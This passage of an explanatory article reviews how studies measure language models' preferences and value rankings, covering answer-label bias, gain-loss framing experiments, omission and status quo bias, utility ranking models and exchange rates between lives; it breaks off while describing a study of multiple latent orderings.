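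Token probabilities can reveal preferences that don't show up in sampled answers. Suppose a model choosing between money and a car answers "A" with 99% probability when the money is Option A and with 95% when the car is. If it were sampled ten times in each order, all twenty answers would be "A" about 54% of the time. Averaging the probabilities across the two orders gives the money 52%. But the money's log-odds are +4.6 in the first order and -2.9 in the second, and their average of +0.83 corresponds to a 70% preference for the money. An indifferent model would give "A" the same probability in both orders.

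Another test is to add a third answer, "I have no preference between these". If the model had been using "A" to express indifference, it should switch to the new answer on the pairs where it always chose "A", and rarely choose it on the others. A model with a slight preference and a fixed lean towards "A" should switch less often. The neutral answer needs to appear under every label and in every position, or its own label and position effects will distort the result. The test also needs pairs where the model has a clear preference for comparison, because some models avoid taking sides whenever a prompt allows it.

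In a related test, Huang had 21 of the configurations state their decisions in their own words, without labels or listed answers. Judge models from two families then classified each reply and could mark it as having no clear commitment.

One of the two judge families shared a provider with several of the tested models, but the two agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored. Both found a clear commitment in 97.5% of the 23,035 replies, and these decisions correlated well with the models' ratings (median 0.87). So the models nearly always had a side to state on these dilemmas, including models whose yes/no answers depended heavily on the word or its position. The prompt asked for a decision, so a model with no preference may still have picked a side, but random picks would not have matched its ratings so closely.

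## Experiments that describe the same outcome as a gain or a loss

In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine an outbreak that would kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. One group read about the programmes' outcomes in terms of lives saved, and another read about the same outcomes in terms of deaths.

| | Gain wording | Loss wording |
|---|---|---|
| Sure option | 200 people will be saved | 400 people will die |
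| Gamble | One chance in three that all 600 are saved, otherwise no one is | One chance in three that nobody dies, otherwise all 600 do |

If 200 of the 600 people live, 400 die, so each row appears to describe a single programme. Anyone who prefers the sure option in the first column should also prefer it in the second. According to *The joint effect of framing and defaults on choice behavior*, about 72% of the first group chose the sure option, compared with about 22% of the second group. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* calls the effect reliable and notes that hundreds of papers have reported it.

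### Prospect theory's explanation

Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky had published two years earlier, says that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. "200 people will be saved" suggests comparing the outcome with everyone dying, and "400 people will die" suggests comparing it with everyone living. The theory also says that each additional unit matters less than the one before. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, write the standard value function as

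$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{\sigma} & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ -\lambda(-x)^{\sigma} & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

where $\sigma$ below 1 produces the diminishing effect and $\lambda$ above 1 makes losses count for more than equal gains.

Take $\sigma = 0.5$, which turns the powers into square roots. Saving 200 people for certain is worth $\sqrt{200}$, about 14.1. Saving 600 is worth 24.5, and a one-in-three chance of it is worth 8.2, so the sure option wins. In the loss version, 400 certain deaths are worth $-20\lambda$, and a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths is worth $-16.3\lambda$, so the gamble wins. Since $\lambda$ multiplies both loss figures, a stronger dislike of losses cannot change the choice. The reversal comes from the diminishing effect of additional lives. (Prospect theory also allows people to distort probabilities, which this calculation ignores.)

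### Six models and four emergencies

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) wrote four scenarios with this structure for *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*. The things at risk were 600 people in an outbreak, a $600,000 reserve fund, 600 units of city equipment in a storm and 600 hectares of forest in a wildfire. The sure option always saved a third of what was at risk, and the gamble saved everything or nothing. The gamble's chance of saving everything was one in three for the outbreak and the storm, and between 10% and 50% for the fund and the wildfire.

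Each scenario had a gain and a loss wording, and each model answered every version 30 times at temperature 1. The researchers randomised which option came first, so a preference for a letter or a position would not produce a systematic gap between the wordings. In some conditions, the model could open up to two, three or four of seven cards with information such as cost, timing and the worst case before choosing.

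| Model | Sure option, gain wording | Sure option, loss wording | Gap in points, no cards | Gap, two cards | Gap, four cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 17 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 44 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 36 | 66 |

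Without cards, all six models chose the sure option 27 to 79 percentage points less often under loss wording than under gain wording. Chandramouli and Gernand estimated the probability of the sure option under each wording directly, from 120 runs. Random variation between runs cannot explain the differences, because even the smallest has a 95% confidence interval from 18 to 36 points.

These gaps and the 50-point gap in the 1981 experiment measure different things. The human figure describes how many people chose each option, whereas GPT-4.1's 100% means that one model gave the same answer every time. A model can therefore have a larger gap than a human sample without being more sensitive to framing than a typical person.

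The size of the gap also depended on the exact sentences. Chandramouli and Gernand had Claude Opus 5.5 write two paraphrases of each original scenario, keeping the numbers and the gain or loss wording. Without cards, the gap varied by 7 to 50 points across the three versions, depending on the model. The direction of the framing effect is well supported for these models, but a single wording gives a poor estimate of its size.

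### Why more information narrowed the gap

With two cards, the gap was smaller in every model. Before running most of the experiment, Chandramouli and Gernand had decided to treat a gap as negligible only if its whole confidence interval lay within 10 points of zero. Of the 18 combinations of model and card limit, only GPT-4.1 with four cards and Qwen3 with two met this standard.

The gaps may have shrunk for reasons other than reduced sensitivity to wording. Chandramouli and Gernand warn that part of the drop from no cards to two may come from a change in the prompt. The model answered immediately when there were no cards, but when there were cards it picked them first and answered in a second turn. The cards also tended to favour the sure option. For the gamble, they listed delays, side effects and wider damage if it failed, and only the benefits card described an advantage. Most models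 opened the worst-case and reliability cards, which both stress the gamble's risks.

When a model becomes more likely to choose the sure option under both wordings, the gap between them can shrink in percentage points even if the wording's effect on the log-odds stays the same. As with the pull towards the first option, the same change in log-odds moves a probability less when the model is nearly certain. This may have happened with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a regression over all versions of the scenarios, loss wording lowered its log-odds of choosing the sure option by about 2.1 both with no cards and with four, although the four-card estimate is imprecise. Its gap in percentage points shrank by about three-quarters from no cards to four.

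This explanation does not fit GPT-4o-mini's choices. Under loss wording, it chose the sure option in 60% of runs with two cards but only 34% with four, even though most of the extra information favoured the sure option. Chandramouli and Gernand do not identify the cause. The models chose their own cards, so the number of cards and their content changed together.

Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the original scenarios to 198 students at Penn State University, who could open up to four cards. When students had opened at most one card, they chose the sure option 69% of the time under gain wording and 49% under loss wording. When they had opened more, there was no clear difference. But the outbreak and fund scenarios always came first and used gain wording, while the storm and wildfire scenarios always came last and used loss wording. The 19-point difference (calculated before rounding) could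 therefore partly reflect the topics, or students getting tired. Students also decided how many cards to open, and Chandramouli and Gernand say the comparison cannot show that information reduces framing effects in people.

### Advice that moves in and out of "uncertain"

People more often ask a model whether to do something than which of two gambles it prefers. For *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 questions about whether to do something, covering health, money, education or careers, and legal or consumer problems. In one, the user is thinking of putting $8,000 of their $20,000 savings into a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60% chance of a positive financial outcome, and the loss version gives a 40% chance of not getting one. Seven models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain", with the chance of success set at 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%.

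The recommendation differed between the gain and loss versions in 32.4% of cases. It reversed between "yes" and "no" in only 0.6% of cases, and 98% of the changes were to or from "uncertain". Most changes went from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording (1,301 cases) or from "yes" to "uncertain" (681). These two kinds make up 92% of all 2,153 changes, so loss wording consistently made the advice more negative, whereas random variation would produce changes in both directions.

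GPT-4o-mini changed its recommendation in 63% of cases, while the other six models ranged from 22% to 33%. The models also rated the risk of the proposed action on a five-point scale, and their ratings averaged 0.29 points higher under loss wording. This difference was largest when success was unlikely (0.54 points at a 20% chance of success, compared with 0.11 at 80%). Three people who did not know which wording each reply answered also judged that the replies to loss wording presented the action as riskier (3.51 against 3.24).

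Zhang and colleagues then checked how often three of the models changed their recommendations when given the same prompt again. They rewrote 32 scenarios in a conversational style and ran each prompt three times. Recommendations differed in 7.1% of comparisons between runs of the same prompt and in 34.3% of comparisons between a gain version and a loss version. Random variation therefore accounts for only a small part of the effect.

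The conversational rewriting barely changed the framing effect. Loss wording raised the risk rating by 0.363 points in both the original and the rewritten prompts. In Chandramouli and Gernand's results, by contrast, paraphrasing changed the gap by as much as 50 points. Their paraphrases also reworded the descriptions of the outcomes, whereas Zhang and colleagues rewrote the text around the probability and then inserted the gain or loss sentence. The two results are consistent if the effect depends on the sentence that states the gain or loss and hardly on the surrounding text.

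### Putting probabilities into one standard form

Zhang and colleagues also tried two ways of reducing the effect. The first, which they call probability canonicalization, replaces either version with a sentence that states both a 60% probability of a positive outcome and a 40% probability of no positive outcome. The share of recommendations that changed fell from 34.2% to 6.7%, and the difference in risk ratings nearly disappeared.

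Standardising turns the gain and loss versions into the same text, so comparing them amounts to running one prompt twice. The 6.7% is in effect another retest baseline, which explains why it is so close to the 7.1% measured earlier. The experiment confirms that a system giving advice can avoid inconsistent answers by rewriting users' probabilities before the model sees them, but it does not show that the model itself became less sensitive to framing. The standard sentence also puts the chance of success first, and one that began with the chance of failure might produce different advice.

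The second method kept the gain or loss sentence but told the model to work out both probabilities before answering and to ignore whether the outcome was phrased positively or negatively. Recommendations still changed in 22.8% of cases, about three times the retest baseline. This method better tests whether a model can disregard the frame, and the three models mostly could not. Such instructions can also reduce accuracy, which fell by 4.4% when Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, gave three models debiasing instructions for a mixed set of judgement problems, some of them about status-quo bias.

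### Whether reasoning models are immune

Ge and colleagues compared 20 models on choices between gambles. The models trained in mathematical reasoning came close to maximising the expected payoff. The conversational models were less consistent, and their choices depended more on whether outcomes were described as gains or losses. Chandramouli and Gernand did not test reasoning models, because Ge and colleagues had found them largely insensitive to this framing.

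However, their loss versions changed the outcomes as well as the wording. One gain version offers a choice between $3,500 for certain and an 80% chance of $5,000. In the loss version, the choice is between losing $3,500 for certain and an 80% chance of losing $5,000. Because the outcomes differ, description invariance does not require the same choice in both versions.

The measure of consistency adds to the problem. Ge and colleagues count a respondent as consistent when the choice reverses between the two versions.

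| Respondent | Choice between gains | Choice between losses | Counts as consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the expected payoff | Gamble | Sure loss | Yes |
| Follows prospect theory | Sure gain | Gamble | Yes |
| Always avoids risk | Sure gain | Sure loss | No |

A person who takes the sure gain but gambles on losses, the pattern that made the disease problem famous, gets a perfect score. Someone who dislikes risk whether the outcome is a gain or a loss gets the lowest score, although this preference is not irrational. The scoring may partly explain why people seemed less affected by framing than the conversational models, a result that surprised Ge and colleagues.

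Their results show that reasoning models calculate expected payoffs more reliably. This would not help a model choose in the disease problem, because both programmes save 200 people on average. In the advice experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 each changed their recommendation in 33% of cases. Ge and colleagues class Gemini 2.5 Pro as a reasoning model, and GPT-5 also reasons before answering. On the 32 rewritten scenarios, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 14%, the lowest of the three models. Reasoning may reduce the effect, but it did not eliminate it in these models.

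### Does "200 will be saved" mean "at least 200"?

Some psychologists doubt that the two versions of the disease problem describe the same programmes. "200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400, so a reader might assume that some of them could also survive. Similarly, "400 people will die" could mean at least 400. The sure option would then save 200 or more people under gain wording and 200 or fewer under loss wording. If the gamble doesn't have this ambiguity, it is sensible to choose the sure option under gain wording and the gamble under loss wording.

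*Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* calls this the lower-bounding hypothesis. It reviews work by the psychologist David Mandel, who found that people were most likely to read numbers as minimums when a sure option was incompletely described. A complete description accounts for everyone, for example "200 people will be saved and 400 will not be saved". As the paper's title states, the framing effect persists when the descriptions of both options are matched and complete. The ambiguity therefore cannot explain the whole effect in people, though it may make the effect larger when the description is incomplete.

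Complete descriptions do not answer a broader objection. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* argues that a speaker's choice of frame implicitly communicates a reference point, so logical equivalence is the wrong standard for judging a listener's response. Somebody who mentions only the deaths may be hinting that the programme is a bad one. In the advice experiment, a user who mentions the 40% chance of failure sounds more worried about the investment than one who mentions the 60% chance of success, and a human adviser might reasonably respond with more caution. This would explain why models gave more negative advice under loss wording, but it doesn't make their answers better measurements of values. If the advice depends on guesses about the user's mood, it does not show only how the model weighs risks.

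The models could also have been affected by the lower-bound reading, in which "200 people" means "at least 200 people". Chandramouli and Gernand added "for certain" to the sure option, but this does not rule out that reading, because a programme can be certain to save at least 200 people. One paraphrase of the outbreak scenario did say "exactly 200 people", and one of the storm scenario said "exactly 400 units". Each was a single scenario in a larger set, so the overall figures can't be used to tell whether "exactly" reduced the effect. A clean test would add "exactly" to every sure option under both wordings.

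Ambiguous wording may account for part of the gap without cards, and the information cards give some indirect evidence for this. A model might read "400 units are lost for certain" as a minimum, but the worst-case card lists the loss as 400 units, which rules out a larger loss. Opening this card should therefore make the sure option look better under loss wording, and most of the change did occur under that wording. Ambiguity cannot be the main explanation for GPT-4o-mini, which opened the worst-case card in 95% of its runs with four cards and still had a gap of 66 points.

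The advice experiment supports the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues told models to calculate the complementary probability, so the models were unlikely to read "40%" as "at least 40%". The models' advice still changed far more often between the gain and loss wordings than between identical runs.

### A famous example or a general tendency

Hundreds of papers and many textbooks discuss the disease problem, so models have probably encountered both the question and the usual human answers. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, point out that language models tend to reproduce the most frequent patterns in their training data. A model could therefore choose the sure option under gain wording and the gamble under loss wording because those answers usually accompany the problem in its training data.

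New scenarios can test this if they are different enough. Without cards, all six models in Chandramouli and Gernand's study showed the effect when the outbreak was worded as a gain, and again when it was worded as a loss and the wording of the other topics was also switched. The storm, wildfire and reserve fund scenarios are not part of the textbook problem, but they reuse its distinctive numbers, with 600 units at risk, a sure option that keeps 200, and often a one-in-three gamble. A model could therefore still recognise the problem.

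With cards, two models responded differently to the familiar outbreak scenario than to the others. When the outbreak's sure option was "400 people will die for certain", GPT-4.1 chose it in 73% of runs and GPT-4o in 66%. In every other scenario, both models chose the sure option at least 96% of the time. Without the outbreak, their gaps with cards were at most 3 points. Chandramouli and Gernand suggest that the models may be recognising the classic problem or reacting to the explicit mention of deaths. A version with 400 deaths in a different setting and with different numbers would help separate these explanations, as would an outbreak in which 400 people "will not be saved".

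The questions used by Zhang and colleagues are much further from the original disease problem. They ask for advice on a single action, use several probabilities and do not offer a choice between a sure option and a gamble. GPT-5 wrote the initial pool of scenarios, which the researchers then screened and revised. All seven models gave different advice under gain and loss wording, so memory of the disease problem is not enough to explain the effect. Models may have learned a more general habit from human writing, such as giving more cautious advice after negative words, which would also affect questions that are not in any textbook.

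### Moral dilemmas: doing nothing and answering "no"

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, studied two biases that are easy to confuse. Omission bias is a preference for inaction over action, while yes–no bias is a preference for answering either "yes" or "no", regardless of what that answer means in context.

In the first experiment, Cheung and colleagues compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas, and the models showed a stronger omission bias than the people. In the second, with 490 participants, they confirmed this result and also found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", so the phrasing of the question affected the decision even when the physical action stayed the same. People did not show this tendency, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden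 biases in AI's moral advice*.

In an invented example, a nurse must decide whether to report a colleague who has been drinking at work. A researcher can ask a model "Do you report the colleague?" or "Do you keep quiet?", and both questions offer the same two choices. A model with an omission bias chooses to keep quiet whichever question it is asked. A model biased towards "no" chooses to keep quiet when asked the first question but to report the colleague when asked the second.

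Only the second model violates description invariance, and its preference for the word "no" cannot be a genuine elicited value. A consistent preference for inaction could be one, because reporting and keeping quiet are different actions and many moral theories distinguish between causing harm and allowing it. A study that only asks whether to act can't distinguish the two models, because both give the same answer. Huang's later experiments also found a tendency to answer "no" in some models.

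### Policies that already exist

Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo asked chatbots about policies with drawbacks for the climate, in a peer-reviewed study covered by ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026). In one dilemma, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advised against introducing the pause. When the staffer instead asked about repealing an existing pause, the same chatbot advised keeping it.

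The study used 24 basic scenarios on animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality. Each appeared with every trade-off from 1% to 100%, once as a new plan and once as an existing one. Across 28,800 replies, six chatbots advised going ahead about 70% of the time for existing plans and 34% for new ones. The chatbots had similar tendencies, and differences between them explained only 6.2% of the variation. The 70% and 34% figures average over trivial and enormous trade-offs, so a study with a narrower range could find quite different figures.

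ScholarPeer describes the dilemma as unchanged except for which side was already in place. The two descriptions are not equivalent, because introducing a rule and keeping one start from different facts, even if both lead to the same pause for the turbines. An existing rule has usually been through some political process, people may have adapted to it, and repealing it takes effort. An adviser who knows nothing else about the policy could reasonably demand more evidence for changing it than for leaving it alone. The 36-point difference therefore measures how much weight the models give to existing arrangements, rather than a gain-loss framing effect.

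It may also reflect a tendency to advise against any proposed action, or simply to answer "no". In the turbine example, the staffer asks about introducing the pause in one version and about repealing it in the other. A model with either tendency would reject the new pause and keep the existing one. A researcher could separate these explanations by also asking whether to keep the existing policy, because a bias towards "no" would then favour repeal.

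One design avoids this problem by asking the model to choose between named options and changing only which one is current. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) uses two options and switches the one marked as the status quo, so that a preference for the content of either option cannot be mistaken for a preference for the status quo. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) uses four ways of dividing a budget that includes funds for car safety, and presents each in turn as the current allocation. All five models it tested considerably favoured the current allocation, though GPT-4o did so less than the others.

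People also show status quo bias. In *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (2023), a large national sample rated the same town layout, designed for walking and cycling, lower when they thought it was only planned than when they thought it was already in place. The chatbots' policy advice could therefore resemble human opinion without giving a consistent answer about how much they value wildlife compared with lower emissions. In the Waterloo study, their advice on recipes and home heating showed no strong sign of status quo bias, though those questions were less tightly controlled than the policy dilemmas.

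## Whole value rankings and how much of their order survives

Many single answers can change without changing the ranking built from them. If a model's answers flip only between outcomes it values almost equally, the outcomes it values very differently stay in order. Studies of whole rankings therefore tend to report more stability than studies of single items, but only part of the order may be stable.

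### From forced choices to a ranking

Mazeika and colleagues rank outcomes with a Thurstonian model, in which each outcome's utility varies around a mean. The Bradley-Terry model, another widely used utility model, gives each outcome $i$ a fixed score $\theta_i$ and converts the scores into choice probabilities:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i}+e^{\theta_j}}$$

The log-odds of choosing $i$ over $j$ are then simply $\theta_i-\theta_j$.

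Suppose a researcher asks a model to choose between the outcomes in each of three pairs 20 times, ten times in each order. The model chooses a 10% fall in global poverty over receiving a horse in 18 answers, and the horse over a kayak in 14. Only differences between scores matter, so the kayak's score can be set to 0. The horse's score is then its log-odds against the kayak, ln(14/6), or 0.85. The fall in poverty scores ln(18/2), or 2.20, higher than the horse, for a total of about 3.0.

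These scores predict that the language model will choose the fall in poverty over the kayak about 95% of the time. A Thurstonian model with equal variances predicts nearly the same rate, 96%. If the language model makes that choice in 19 of 20 answers, one ranking describes all three pairs well. If it does so in only 12, no set of scores can reproduce all three results, and the fitted scores can only approximate them.

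With hundreds of outcomes there are many more pairs than scores, so researchers can leave some pairs out and test whether the scores predict them. Mazeika and colleagues found that these predictions were more accurate for larger models. They also looked for cycles, where a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$. In the largest models, a randomly drawn set of three outcomes formed a cycle less than 1% of the time.

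The wording of a question can also shift the scores. A LessWrong post, *brief explorations in llm value rankings*, treats each question as a contest between two values and adds a bias term to the Bradley-Terry model for questions phrased to favour one of them. In its simplest form, the log-odds become $\theta_i-\theta_j+b$. Without $b$, the effect of the wording would be counted as part of the value's score. Separating the two requires extra information, such as other models' answers to the same question, or an assumption that the wording effects average out over many questions.

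### Five checks on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether their utilities survive five kinds of change to the prompt.

| Check | What changed |
|---|---|
| Translation | The question and the outcomes appeared in English, Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian or Spanish |
| Syntax | Capital letters, punctuation, spacing and typing errors |
| Question wording | Different ways of asking which option the model prefers |
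| Option labels | A/B, C/D, X/Y, 1/2, One/Two, Red/Blue or Alpha/Beta |
| Unrelated context | A software problem with its code came before the question |

They calculated the Pearson correlation between the outcomes' mean utilities for each pair of versions within a check. They show the correlations as heatmaps and describe them as high in all five checks for both models. Random variation probably had little effect on these correlations, because in a separate test each model's utilities at different temperatures correlated above 0.99, although GPT-4o's were more sensitive to the number of answers per prompt.

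They also tracked the utilities of seven randomly chosen outcomes while adding more of the software text before the question in ten stages. They call the drift minimal, and for GPT-4o-mini the slopes of the trend lines lie between −0.06 and 0.07. If these are changes per stage, the steepest line rises by about 0.6 from the first stage to the last. Since most utilities lie between about −3 and 3, that shift could move an outcome past many of its neighbours.

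The checks support a claim of robustness only for the averaged ranking. Every utility averaged the answers over both orders, which cancels much of any pull towards a letter or a position, including GPT-4o's tendency to answer "A" on close pairs. A study that asks each pair in only one order therefore can't rely on these results. The checks also used only two models, both OpenAI products from 2024, and small open models have shown much larger label effects.

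The checks also hardly changed the descriptions of the outcomes. The third check reworded the question around them, and only the translations replaced all of their wording. None of them reworded an outcome from a gain to a loss. This matters for these two models in particular, because Chandramouli and Gernand found that loss wording, without extra information, made both much less likely to choose the sure option. A ranking can therefore be stable across seven languages and still depend on whether the outcomes mention deaths or survivors.

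### Why a correlation of 0.96 can hide local disorder

In a hypothetical ranking, 50 outcomes fall into five blocks of ten, from disasters at the bottom to great benefits at the top. A change of prompt keeps the blocks in order but shuffles the outcomes within each block at random.

Within a block of $m$ outcomes, the old and new ranks of an outcome are then unrelated, and the expected squared difference between them is

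$$\mathbb{E}[d^2] = \frac{m^2-1}{6} = \frac{99}{6} = 16.5$$

Over all 50 outcomes the squared differences add up to 825 on average. Spearman's formula gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\rho] = 1-\frac{6 \times 825}{50 \times (50^2-1)} \approx 0.96$$

So even a model with no stable order within any block should produce a correlation of 0.96. The top outcome stays first only one time in ten. Kendall's correlation, which is based on how many pairs keep their order, is lower, at about 0.82, because 225 of the 1,225 pairs lie within a block and half of those reverse on average.

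This worry is realistic for a list that contains both a kayak and an asteroid impact. Almost any sensible set of answers puts the asteroid far below the kayak, and such extreme outcomes can produce a high Pearson correlation by themselves. Mazeika and colleagues used random utilities as a baseline and showed that these do not correlate highly with the real ones, but the shuffled blocks would also easily beat that baseline.

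The same paper allows a more demanding comparison, because they also had a model answer as various American politicians and compared the resulting utilities. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, and those of Sanders and Donald Trump at 0.13. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez are political allies but different people, so a correlation of 0.98 between two sets of labels doesn't show that a model kept exactly the same values. Different capable models also have similar utilities. If a change of labels left GPT-4o's ranking no closer to its own earlier ranking than to that of another company's model, the change would be large even if the correlation was high.

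Researchers can detect local disorder by calculating the correlation within each group of similar outcomes, such as gifts or tax policies. They can also count how often a change of prompt reverses a clear preference, say one of at least 80% in one direction. Such reversals would be far more serious than those among near-ties.

A correlation is also hard to interpret when it covers only a few values. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) scores models on five values, including social responsibility and risk-taking, and compares the scores from two sets of prompts, one from psychological measurement and the other from attempts to provoke unsafe replies. The average correlation within a model was 0.87. That is strong agreement for such different prompts, but with only five values, a correlation of 0.87 for one model has an approximate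 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.99. The average over models is more reliable than the figure for any one of them.

Averaging over respondents can also hide incoherent answers within a single conversation. In 2024, Rozen and colleagues gave models Schwartz's questionnaire with several prompts, some of which assigned the model a personality. The average order of the values was much the same under every prompt and largely matched international surveys of people. But with the bare questionnaire, the model either gave nearly the same answers for every respondent or rated portraits of the same value inconsistently. The personality prompts reduced these problems to varying degrees.

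### Prompts designed to change the ranking

*Probing the Plasticity and Correlation of LLM Value Systems* (Tang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), subtitled "LLM Value Rankings are Not Stable", seems to contradict these results. The researchers tested eight models from three families with six kinds of prompt: direct instructions, rubrics, examples, scenarios, persuasion and personas. They found that value rankings were much easier to influence in large models than in small ones, and that scenarios were the most effective method.

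Tang and colleagues call the six methods value transformation methods because the prompts are meant to change the ranking, so none of them is a surface change. If a user tells a model to put privacy first and privacy rises in the ranking, the model has followed an instruction. A stated value that never responded to such prompts would be suspicious, just as a positive control that never changed an answer would be.

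The finding about size also fits the earlier evidence. Shen and colleagues found that larger models were steadier under new templates, and Tang and colleagues found them more responsive to deliberate influence. A model that understands prompts better should be better both at ignoring a change of layout and at acting on an argument. The unstable rankings in the subtitle are a problem for anyone who wants a model's priorities to resist persuasion. They give no reason to expect that new option labels will reorder them. (A changed task can also alter preferences, as Trhlik, O’Flynn and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, but that too is more than a surface change.)

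### A hierarchy that disappears when the model can be neutral

The most widely discussed ranking from Mazeika and colleagues concerns human lives. They inferred from GPT-4o's forced choices that it valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and both above lives in the United States. Khan and colleagues suspected that this ranking arose because the model was not offered a neutral answer.

Researchers asked GPT-4o to compare saving a person from one country with saving a person from another. They tested every pair of 11 countries in both orders, three times each. One version used a four-point scale from "strongly prefer Option A" to "strongly prefer Option B", and the other used a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle. On the four-point scale, some countries scored higher than others. On the five-point scale, GPT-4o chose "no preference" in every comparison, so all 11 countries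 scored exactly 0.50.

Khan and colleagues conclude that outputs like these "are largely constructed responses to specific elicitation paradigms". On this reading, the hierarchy is an artefact. A model that values all lives equally still has to choose one, and its choice may depend on something like how often a country appears near certain words in the training data. Once a researcher averages enough answers, this tie-breaker looks like a preference.

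GPT-4o may instead have a weak preference that the neutral answer conceals. Most people would consider "no preference" the right reply to a question about whose life counts for more, and developers train models to give acceptable replies. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny any preference between countries if asked outright, and they regard the pattern across many forced choices as more revealing. An answer that never varies is also poor evidence of how closely the model weighed the options, since the model may be following a rule about such questions rather than comparing the options.

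The published results don't decide between the two, partly because the four-point hierarchy may contain a good deal of noise. Each country's score averages 60 ratings. If GPT-4o had picked at random between the two mild answers, "somewhat prefer A" and "somewhat prefer B", the 11 scores would still have spread over about 0.07 on the 0-to-1 scale. Khan and colleagues report no test of whether the differences between countries exceed chance. They claim to have reproduced only the broad finding of unequal scores, not the particular order. If the order matched the one from the original forced choices, random tie-breaking would be an unlikely explanation, though a consistent association from the training data would remain possible.

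A better test would use unequal numbers, such as a choice between saving two people from the United States, saving one person from Japan, and "no preference". A model that values lives equally should save the two Americans. If GPT-4o values one Japanese life as much as ten American ones, as Mazeika and colleagues estimate, it should save the Japanese person even when "no preference" is available. Choosing "no preference" would fit neither valuation and would suggest that the model avoids such comparisons as a rule.

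### How exchange rates magnify small shifts

The figure of ten lives to one comes from a further calculation on top of the utilities. For each country $X$, Mazeika and colleagues asked about different numbers of lives and fitted a curve to the utilities:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

The slope $a_X$ describes how strongly the model responds to the number of lives. The intercept $b_X$ is the utility of saving one life. If two countries have the same slope $a$, the number of lives in country $X$ that the model treats as equal to one life in country $Y$ is

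$$N = e^{(b_Y-b_X)/a}$$

Both the division by $a$ and the exponential can turn a small gap between utilities into a large rate. The values in the next table are invented. The third column gives the probability that a Thurstonian model with variances of 0.5 assigns to saving the person from country $Y$ when the choice is between one life from each country.

| Slope $a$ | Utility gap $b_Y-b_X$ | Saves the person from $Y$, one against one | Exchange rate |
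|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 87% | 10 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 79% | 5 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 59% | 10 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 56% | 5 to 1 |

An exchange rate of ten to one can describe a model with a strong preference between countries, or one with a slight preference whose choices depend little on numbers. In the second case, a rewording that changes the choices by three percentage points halves the rate. Most of the ranking could stay unchanged, and a shift of 0.07 in one utility would not noticeably change a correlation over hundreds of outcomes.

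The five robustness checks compared utilities, so they don't show whether the exchange rates are stable. Mazeika and colleagues checked how well the curves fit and removed any good whose mean squared error exceeded 0.05. But that threshold allows a typical error of about 0.22 per outcome, nearly as large as the gap in the third row of the table. Fitting one curve through several quantities averages out part of the error, but an exchange rate still needs its own confidence interval, calculated over different prompts, before anyone can treat it as a property of the model.

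This calculation could also reconcile the two studies of country preferences. If GPT-4o's slope is shallow, its preference between single lives could be too weak to show when the model can give a neutral answer, even though the exchange rate looks shocking. This explanation depends on the fitted slopes, which deserve as much attention as the exchange rates.

The evidence on trade-offs over time has a similar weakness. Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between $1,000 now and a different sum after up to 60 months, and estimated the later sum at which each model would be indifferent. Their main analysis excluded models whose answers did not produce a consistent curve. That is reasonable for describing the shape of the curve, but it means the results don't show how often models make consistent trade-offs.

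### One ranking or several

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) suggest that a model's answers may combine several rankings, each internally consistent, as a parliament's votes do. They dispute the assumption made so far that a model has one ranking, which the prompt distorts and random variation obscures.

A combination of consistent rankings can produce an inconsistent total. Suppose a car must hit one of three people, and a model follows each of these orders a third of the time, with the person it would sacrifice first on the left:

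- athlete, executive, old woman
- executive, old woman, athlete
- old woman, athlete, executive

The model then sacrifices the athlete rather than the executive, the executive rather than the old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete, each in two-thirds of its answers. This cycle is Condorcet's voting paradox. Chawla and colleagues found a cycle among similar characters in the answers of GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI.

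They gave seven open models every pairing of 50 items in each of four tasks. Two tasks were subjective: choosing the funnier joke and choosing whom a self-driving car should sacrifice. The other two had correct answers: comparing the populations of American cities and comparing the half-lives of isotopes. Every pair appeared in four prompt wordings and both orders, with repeated samples.

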